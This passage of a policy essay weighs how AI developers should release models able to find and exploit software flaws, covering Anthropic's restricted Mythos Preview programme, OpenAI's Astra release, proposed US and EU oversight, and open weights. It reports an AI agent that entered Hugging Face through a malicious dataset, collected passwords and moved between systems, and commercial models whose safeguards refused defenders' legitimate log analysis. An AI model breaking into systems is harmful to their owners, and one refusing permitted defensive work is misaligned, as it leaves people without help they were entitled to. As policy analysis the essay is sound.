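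Others have questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked them for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic claimed 421 patches when its detailed list showed only 202. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

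Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check and fix flaws. The *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Organisations that could pay staff to repair their own code did much better. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. The partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the date of the update, although Anthropic gave no total for fixes. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

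The head start therefore helped large organisations much more than it helped volunteers. A longer restriction would not have helped the volunteers much unless someone also paid for more of them. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million for using the model but only $4 million for the open-source organisations. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

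Attackers have not yet made much visible use of the flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Glasswing had led to 126 published entries, with one confirmed attack. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, likewise found that criminals mostly used AI to improve their existing methods. These figures are consistent with a successful head start, but also with most of the flaws not being worth attacking. They also cover only published vulnerabilities, and most of Anthropic's findings are still secret.

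Other people may find the same flaws despite the secrecy. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others, possibly including attackers, were finding the same bugs. The head start therefore depends on Anthropic reporting flaws promptly, estimating correctly how long it has before rivals catch up, and choosing partners for the good they can do, when many of the obvious candidates are its customers or investors. Stenberg signed a contract for access to the model but never got access, and someone else eventually ran the scan for curl.

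### Reversibility and example

A developer can correct a decision to wait more easily than a decision to release. A single overnight request was enough to produce an exploit with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could not have recalled that exploit once a customer had it. But Anthropic could widen access later, and it did.

This argument is strong when the delay is short and the possible harm is severe. It is weaker when waiting leaves hospitals and small software projects exposed to flaws that the model could have found for them. A company deciding alone may overestimate or underestimate the harm from waiting. Lost sales push it towards release. Fear of blame pushes it towards waiting, because the public will blame it if its model causes a disaster but is unlikely to blame it for a break-in that the withheld model could have prevented. The delay also protects people only if the developer keeps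 the withheld model secure.

Finally, public restraint by one developer can make caution normal for others. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. The company described its tests in far more detail than its few dozen partners needed, and it invited other developers to help set industry standards. A company considering a similar restriction can now point to a competitor that did the same, and to a detailed example of how to give defenders access first.

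Whether others follow for the right reasons depends partly on whether they believe Anthropic gave something up. Anthropic planned to charge partners once their free credits ran out. They would pay $25 per million tokens (the fragments of words a model processes) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gained much attention, which Stenberg regarded as the main point. A rival that sees the decision as a sacrifice may learn that safety sometimes has to come before sales. If it sees the decision as good business instead, it may copy the announcement and test less carefully.

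## The case for a public authority

People who think Anthropic handled Mythos Preview well can still object that the decision should not have been Anthropic's to make. The company chose which organisations could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Hospitals and water companies that were not chosen will be less prepared when attackers get one. Deciding whose safety comes first is a political choice, and people normally expect a government to make such choices and answer for them.

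When a public body rations something important, it usually has to publish its criteria in advance, give reasons when it refuses someone, and answer complaints before a court or tribunal. Organisations that wanted Mythos Preview in April had none of these protections. Nobody outside Anthropic had agreed the criteria for choosing partners, the company did not have to explain its refusals, and those it turned away had nowhere to appeal. When the access Stenberg had been promised for curl never came, he could do little except write about it.

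The need for a public decision grows with the gap between the withheld model and the models on general sale. Companies choose their customers all the time, and a software company isn't expected to get public permission to try out a new product with a few clients. But those left out of an ordinary trial lose very little, whereas an organisation without Mythos Preview had few substitutes for several months and would later face attackers with similar models. The argument for leaving the choice to the company is stronger when the withheld model is only slightly better than what anyone can buy, as seems to have been the case for curl.

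### A ministry asks for early access

A hypothetical country's president has just won re-election in a vote that the opposition calls fraudulent. The courts have stopped ruling against the government, and two newspapers have closed. An American developer is withholding a powerful hacking model, and the country's energy ministry writes to ask for early access so that its engineers can find and fix flaws in the software that runs the national power grid. The request is reasonable because a winter blackout would kill supporters of both sides.

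If the opposition forms a rival government and sends its own request, the company would have to decide which government to deal with, and granting either request would amount to recognising the side that sent it. Foreign ministries have long experience of this problem, but software companies have almost none. The company would also have to judge whether the country is still democratic enough to trust. The ratings it could consult, from Freedom House and the V-Dem Institute, come out once a year and describe the year before, so they would not yet cover the disputed vote.

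The company would then have to guess what the ministry would do with the model. A model that can find a flaw in a control system can also find one in an opposition leader's phone. Monitoring would help only partly, because defenders have to write exploits too, and a request to break into a common type of router looks the same whether the router is in a substation or a newsroom. The company might catch an official who typed in a dissident's name, but it would probably miss one who had the model write a general exploit and then ran that exploit elsewhere.

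Refusing would also do harm by leaving millions of people, most of whom had no part in the disputed vote, more exposed to an attack on the grid. The government would call the refusal foreign support for the opposition. If the company agreed, a larger and more authoritarian neighbour could demand the same treatment and threaten to shut the company out of its market.

A rule such as "give it to defenders first" does not settle the case, because the ministry defends the grid but may also attack its opponents. The rule also does not specify whose defenders count. An American company will tend to think first of the firms whose products its customers use, while for people in a smaller country the most important defender may be their national cybersecurity agency. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should check whether its business will contribute to abuses,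 so the developer would have to investigate the ministry. It would still have no rule for weighing a possible abuse against a possible blackout.

The developer could avoid many of the hard cases by giving the model to the manufacturers of the grid's control software, who would fix the flaws for all their customers, whatever their politics. This would not cover programs that the ministry's own engineers wrote. Glasswing began largely this way, with big makers of software and hardware. But once it took in power and water suppliers across many countries, Anthropic was already choosing between countries.

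The example also shows a weakness in the case for a public authority. An American regulator would have legal authority and diplomats to consult, but it would answer to American voters, not to the people who depend on this grid. It might also favour allies more than the company would. For the people who depend on the grid to see a decision as legitimate, governments would need some agreement about who gets access, and a national regulator cannot supply that alone.

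### Outside criteria and the developer's reply

Several researchers took a similar view when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But Barez said such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process", and asked for independent oversight and a way to learn how the company had decided. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as one small step and wanted clear, enforceable regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies".

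Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Governments regulate cars in two different ways. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and a regulator can order a recall later. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. Under both systems a public body sets the standard for brakes, whereas AI developers mostly set their own standards.

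In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding safety standards set by the government. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, because voluntary transparency goes only as far as AI companies allow.

Developers can still reply that no authority exists to make the decision, so a company that waits for one must either release its model or hold it back. They can add that neither option is more democratic than choosing partners carefully.

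This is a good reason for a company to decide, but it does not justify deciding without criteria, reasons or appeals. A company could, on its own, publish how it ranks applicants, tell those it refuses why, and let an outside panel reconsider refusals, much like the neutral board that researchers at Stanford suggested. A more ambitious scheme would have an outside body write the criteria and developers justify each choice against them. A national testing institute with guaranteed access to new models could then refer a dangerous one to a regulator. If the criteria were published, applicants would learn what to say and a government that was refused would take offence, but officials who license arms exports already deal with both problems.

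### The White House accord

So far the US government has mainly asked companies to check themselves more thoroughly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, including for risks in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

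None of these layers takes the release decision away from the company. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company's tests work perfectly, its managers could still release a model that the tests showed to be dangerous. The accord also adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

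The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may start a month before there are any standards to audit against. An auditor that the company chooses, checking standards that the company wrote, can still catch carelessness and broken promises, but it is much less likely to object that the standards are too weak.

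The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees this work. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders said they would not tolerate late reports, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

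Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have an organisation of this kind, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. FINRA has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government commission supervises it. Without such a law, an AI organisation could expel a developer, but the developer could carry on as before.

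### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals from members of Congress go further, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and in what happens if the government does nothing.

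The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Its main requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's November revision turned the federal rules into a minimum that states can exceed. It also added AI that improves itself to the dangers the bill covers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The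 revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would decide for itself whether to release a model unless the government stepped in.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model. If officials were slow or undecided, the model would stay off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act it would go on sale, because that act allows release unless the government objects. A licence therefore protects the public better when the regulator is overworked, but it could also delay a harmless model for months.

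The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release and before internal use, since a developer may go on using a model it withholds from the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her congressional office, Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

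That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its safety standards would have begun to apply around October 2027. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models well before then. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but regard this delay as its biggest problem.

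The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations to test models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, argued that a competitive market of such verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) doubted this when commenting on a regulatory blueprint that also assumed private assessors. It said that an industry of assessors would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. In such a small market, a verifier that lost one customer by being strict might also lose a fifth of its business.

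Government testing needs skilled staff, however. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that checks before release will have real force only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, can keep up with every new model. Britain's AISI has shown that a public body can do such work, since its tests of Mythos Preview were among the best outside evidence on the model. But AISI had no power to delay a release, so a mistake in its results mattered less than one by a licensing office would.

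None of the three proposals is likely to become law soon. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Their prospects should then improve, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats would still normally need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11, along with about 30 Republicans in the House.

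Developers' positions have shifted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly argued for licensing powerful models, and finds that agreement is now forming around the milder step of publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. States may act before Congress does. In November, California put forward proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies.

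### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

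Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in Europe. They assess the risks and decide for themselves, much as American carmakers certify their own brakes, and the Commission can intervene afterwards. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and withdrawing a model later does not remove open weights or exploits that people already have. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has much less power over a model that a company keeps to itself.

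### Which of these would take over the decision

| Arrangement | Status and timing | Who decides on a release | Test | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors hired by 31 December | The developer | The company's own controls, which an outside auditor checks | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed; revised November 2026 | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal standards | The government can block the model |
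| MONITOR Act | Proposed; introduced 3 December 2026 | The regulator, before release | Independent evaluation before approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; emergency power almost at once, most measures after 18 months | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Government standards and government evaluators | Blocked release, civil penalties and liability |
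| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | The developer, subject to later intervention | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Only the MONITOR Act would fully transfer the release decision to a public authority. The SAFE AI Act would transfer much of it, because the government would set the standard a model has to meet. The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act leave the decision with the developer but let a public authority overrule it. The White House accord provides only for checks on how the company reached its decision.

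All the legal powers in the table stop or restrict a model, so they can correct a developer that releases too much but not one that shares too little. Hashim and colleagues describe nothing in the three American proposals that would settle who gets a withheld model first, the choice that raised the question of legitimacy. The energy ministry in the example would still have to write to the company. A regulator that could license models could have refused Mythos Preview a general release, but Anthropic would still have chosen the partners.

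## The case for broad access

Some people object to a short list of approved users, no matter who draws it up. They accept that a model like Mythos Preview is dangerous, but think the world is safer if most people can use it, with safeguards, than if only a few dozen organisations can. OpenAI has often defended this view. On 7 August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company did not think it "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few", as Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026) reported. He was writing about Astra, which OpenAI planned to make generally available, and added that the company needed a little longer to do this safely because of the model's hacking ability.

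OpenAI and Anthropic had already released similar models under very different policies. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, Anthropic let about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale with strict safeguards and offered vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions, though these still would not write malware or help steal passwords. The two models performed similarly on AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten.

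### Power over everyone's software

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now held powerful attacks on "almost every software project you've heard of". Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted her and added that thieves now had much more reason to steal the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that relying on one private company for the security of international infrastructure is "not a tenable equilibrium". OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote more generally in *Built for broad benefit* that concentrated power creates fragility and that societies become more resilient when many people share power.

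These critics object to the position Anthropic was in, and their objection would apply to a well-run company too. None of them accused Anthropic of misusing what it had found. OpenAI's policy only partly answers the objection. Letting in more people takes away the partners' privilege, but OpenAI keeps most of its power as the developer because it still decides what its public model refuses to do and who qualifies for the versions with fewer safeguards.

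Only open weights would remove that power, and they would also protect users from losing the model. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after a US export order, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could have done that to a model that customers ran on their own machines.

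### Defenders left off the list

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI began expanding its own vetted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria and automated identity checks instead of choosing defenders by hand, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones.

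Volunteer maintainers have the most obvious complaint. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes them as having been "left to figure it out on their own" while organisations with large budgets bought the best security tools. The foundation welcomed Glasswing and expected it to change this. It did for some maintainers, but Stenberg never received the access promised for curl, which he could have bought himself if the model had been on general sale.

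The case for broad access is harder to make for small hospitals and water companies. OpenAI's plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) admits that many of them could not operate such a model, and proposes to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. This is sensible, but it resembles what Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to large suppliers whose repairs would protect many customers. An organisation with no security staff needs somebody capable to look after its systems more than it needs the option of opening an account itself.

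Poorer countries have had little access through either company's vetted programme. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American, and the June expansion covered organisations in a little over 15 countries. OpenAI plans to work with "trusted democratic allies", a criterion that would also exclude much of the world. The company's general model is much easier to get, but its safeguards limit its use for security work.

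In principle, open weights would be available to everyone. Lambert guessed that running a model the size of Mythos Preview might take about a hundred high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He offered this as a reason not to panic, since few attackers could afford it. But a successful ransomware gang could afford it more easily than a volunteer maintainer. A national security agency or a charity might run one copy and scan software for everyone else, so open weights could still help people who never download them.

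### A defender locked out by safeguards

The best evidence for wider access comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, then collected passwords and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Engineers asked leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

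Fortune (2026) later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. The attacker was a combination of OpenAI's own models, including one it had not yet released. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, took this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Users of a closed model had caused the attack by accident, other closed models had refused to help, and an open model had done the work.

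Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson from the incident. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. This seems the better reading, because the engineers needed a model that would read attack code without refusing, which is much less demanding than finding unknown flaws in an operating system. The case therefore supports keeping moderately capable open models available, but is little evidence for or against publishing the weights of Mythos Preview. It also shows a weakness in relying on safeguards plus vetting, since a company that discovers an intruder can't wait for someone to approve its application.

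### Learning from many users

OpenAI says it learns most by releasing its systems carefully and improving them over time. The Hugging Face case shows what a closed list can miss. Anthropic did not block the Glasswing partners' requests, so their work could not have revealed that the safeguards planned for everyone else would obstruct a company under attack. The problem was discovered because those safeguards were in general use.

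Wide use also leads to repairs. Anthropic's business customers, for example, fixed their own software with a model on general sale. By mid-April, OpenAI's security tool Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws since its recent launch, though OpenAI does not say how many of them people would have found anyway. Attackers also learn from wide use, and some will look for jailbreaks. The developer benefits on balance only if it notices their attempts and can change the safeguards before anyone does much damage.

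### The argument that the ability will spread anyway

OpenAI's April plan says that AI with advanced hacking ability will "almost certainly" become available worldwide. If so, limiting access to a closed list of users mainly determines who will be prepared when attackers get it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models were perhaps six months from matching the leading models at finding bugs. After that, Stamos expected every ransomware gang to be able to find and use flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police.

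Yet Stamos called Glasswing "really necessary". The same forecast can support either policy, because large software makers can make many repairs in six months. The forecast also depends partly on what developers do. If each one publishes a dangerous model because it expects the others to, the forecast will come true sooner than it otherwise would have.

### Safeguarded release and open weights

Advocates of broad access often argue at once for open weights and for general release with safeguards. Altman's remark about "a chosen few" supports only general release, since OpenAI planned to sell access to Astra, not publish its weights. But OpenAI said it would keep Astra's strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

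Open weights also have powerful supporters. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft led an open letter in favour of them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which argued that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure" and that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed, with OpenAI joining late and Anthropic absent. Eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners signed, so many of the companies that gained most from Anthropic's list also wanted openly available models. Some had commercial reasons, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run their own models and Amazon rents them computers.

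A developer that has misjudged a model's danger can still tighten the safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights. It then does not know who has copies or what they are doing with them, so it may not learn of the mistake. Training the model to refuse certain requests offers little protection because, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, anyone can download a model that refuses to hack and retrain it to "hack all day long". Publishing a safer version later does not help either, because nobody has to switch to it. Even Microsoft's letter concedes that a developer cannot control the weights once they are released.

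Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, thinks campaigners should not try to ban them now. He expects governments to act quickly after the first serious attacks, well before hackers could bring down the internet. But a ban then would stop only the next model. Criminals would keep the one they had already used and have little reason to obey the ban.

Lambert, who defends open models, concedes that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing a model's weights becomes morally doubtful. Anthropic's position is closer to this than its critics suggest. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accusing the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A week later, in a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public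 good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House's voluntary safety review would exempt American open-weight models. That would have left the releases that nobody can undo with the least checking beforehand. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging Congress in December to preserve access to open weights.

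### How long a repair takes

Broad access also gives attackers the model early. Amodei disputes the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and the post *The dual-use gap* asks who guarantees that one defender's good model will protect everyone else. Whether defenders gain more depends largely on how fast people can fix the flaws the model finds. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides security work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and getting the patch to users. AI has sped up detection far more than the later steps, as the backlog of Glasswing's unpatched findings shows.

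Users of a web browser that updates itself can have the fix for a flaw within a week, but a flaw in a water plant's controller may remain for ten years if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device and the owner won't replace it sooner. Flaws of the second kind are common because most old code built into equipment is no longer maintained, and AI is making that code easier to analyse without its source code.

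Suppose that an equally capable model will be free to download in six months, whatever the developer does today. Suppose also that each organisation finds its flaw as soon as it has a model, and that nobody else repairs the flaw first. The table shows how long attackers could then use each flaw.

| Who has to repair the flaw | Closed list | General release, if the safeguards hold | Open weights now |
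|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker on the list | None | None | 1 week |
| Browser maker off the list | 1 week | None | 1 week |
| Plant owner on the list | 9.5 years | 9.5 years | 10 years |
| Plant owner off the list | 10 years | 9.5 years | 10 years |

The best argument for safeguarded general release is that a closed list gives no head start to defenders who are not on it. But if attackers can easily get around the safeguards, general release is as bad as open weights until the developer tightens those safeguards.

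Even open weights leave the browser exposed for only a week. A real browser maker might face hundreds of flaws at once, as Mozilla did, so it would want some weeks of private access first. After that, both versions of broad access are defensible.

The figures for the water plant, which look almost equal, don't account for how many people can attack or what anyone can do about it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse to write exploits for old controllers and investigate accounts that keep asking. Once the weights are public, anyone who can afford the hardware can search the controller's code for as long as the plant uses it. The six-month assumption also favors open weights. If other developers would have held back, publishing the model creates years of danger that might have come much later or not at all.

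Open weights are therefore hard to defend for a model that can break into this kind of equipment, unless something equally capable is already free to download. General release with safeguards is still defensible if the developer reserves exploit-writing for vetted users. The plant's owner needs to disconnect the controller from the internet, watch the traffic around it and find the money to replace it sooner. A model with strict safeguards can help plan all of that, and the owner has little use for an exploit.

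## Can a developer judge the danger of its own model?

When OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September 2026, the arrangement was roughly general release with exploit-writing reserved for vetted users. Such an arrangement depends on the developer correctly estimating what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's own staff made both estimates, under rules the company had written, for a product it wanted to sell. Less than four weeks after the release, they held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

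### GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's framework

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a user gives it only a broad goal. The definition contains no numbers, and staff have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how new an attack must be. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about the same results.

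On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The test results were only a few days old, and staff had reached their conclusion the night before. Without waiting to confirm the rating, OpenAI adopted the kind of safeguards its framework requires for a Critical model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, monitored every use in which the model could act on its own, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. OpenAI's legal compliance framework might not have required any of this, because OpenAI applies it to models inside the company only when they might get around human oversight.

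OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although it said Astra had not been involved. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI restarted a large run of this kind on 28 August. Because the break-in and the rating came within weeks of each other, outsiders cannot tell how much the rating alone would have slowed the company.

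By 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough to call Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but staff worried that it might have seen the material during training. They built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the computer's browser had opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

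This is good evidence that Astra was very dangerous, and OpenAI was right to distrust the perfect score. But the company described successful attacks on only a few systems, while the first part of the definition requires many. OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that the first part was met, or whether it was relying on the second part.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It announced on the same day that Astra was rated Critical and that its safeguards met this standard. The safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra for attacks and stop Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. In tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who got past those refusals would still face filters and account monitoring.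 The framework gives no pass mark, so whether this is enough for a Critical model is a matter of judgement.

The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. But in its announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI attributed its conclusions only to "we". It did not name the person who approved the release or describe the group's recommendation, so readers could not tell whether anyone had disagreed.

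OpenAI began the release on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its vetted-access programme, got the model first, and Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that businesses got it first so that they could fix flaws. A few days is a much shorter head start than the months Project Glasswing's members had.

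At launch, customers could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, but not for writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the strongest hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more Daybreak members later. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

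### What outside testers found

Outside tests support OpenAI's view that Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests. In FrontierCyber, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench tests longer attacks. The third set has 22 smaller tasks, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. AISI tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

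| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Irregular's difficulty labels call for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. But the improvement from one model to the next is large at every difficulty level except the highest.

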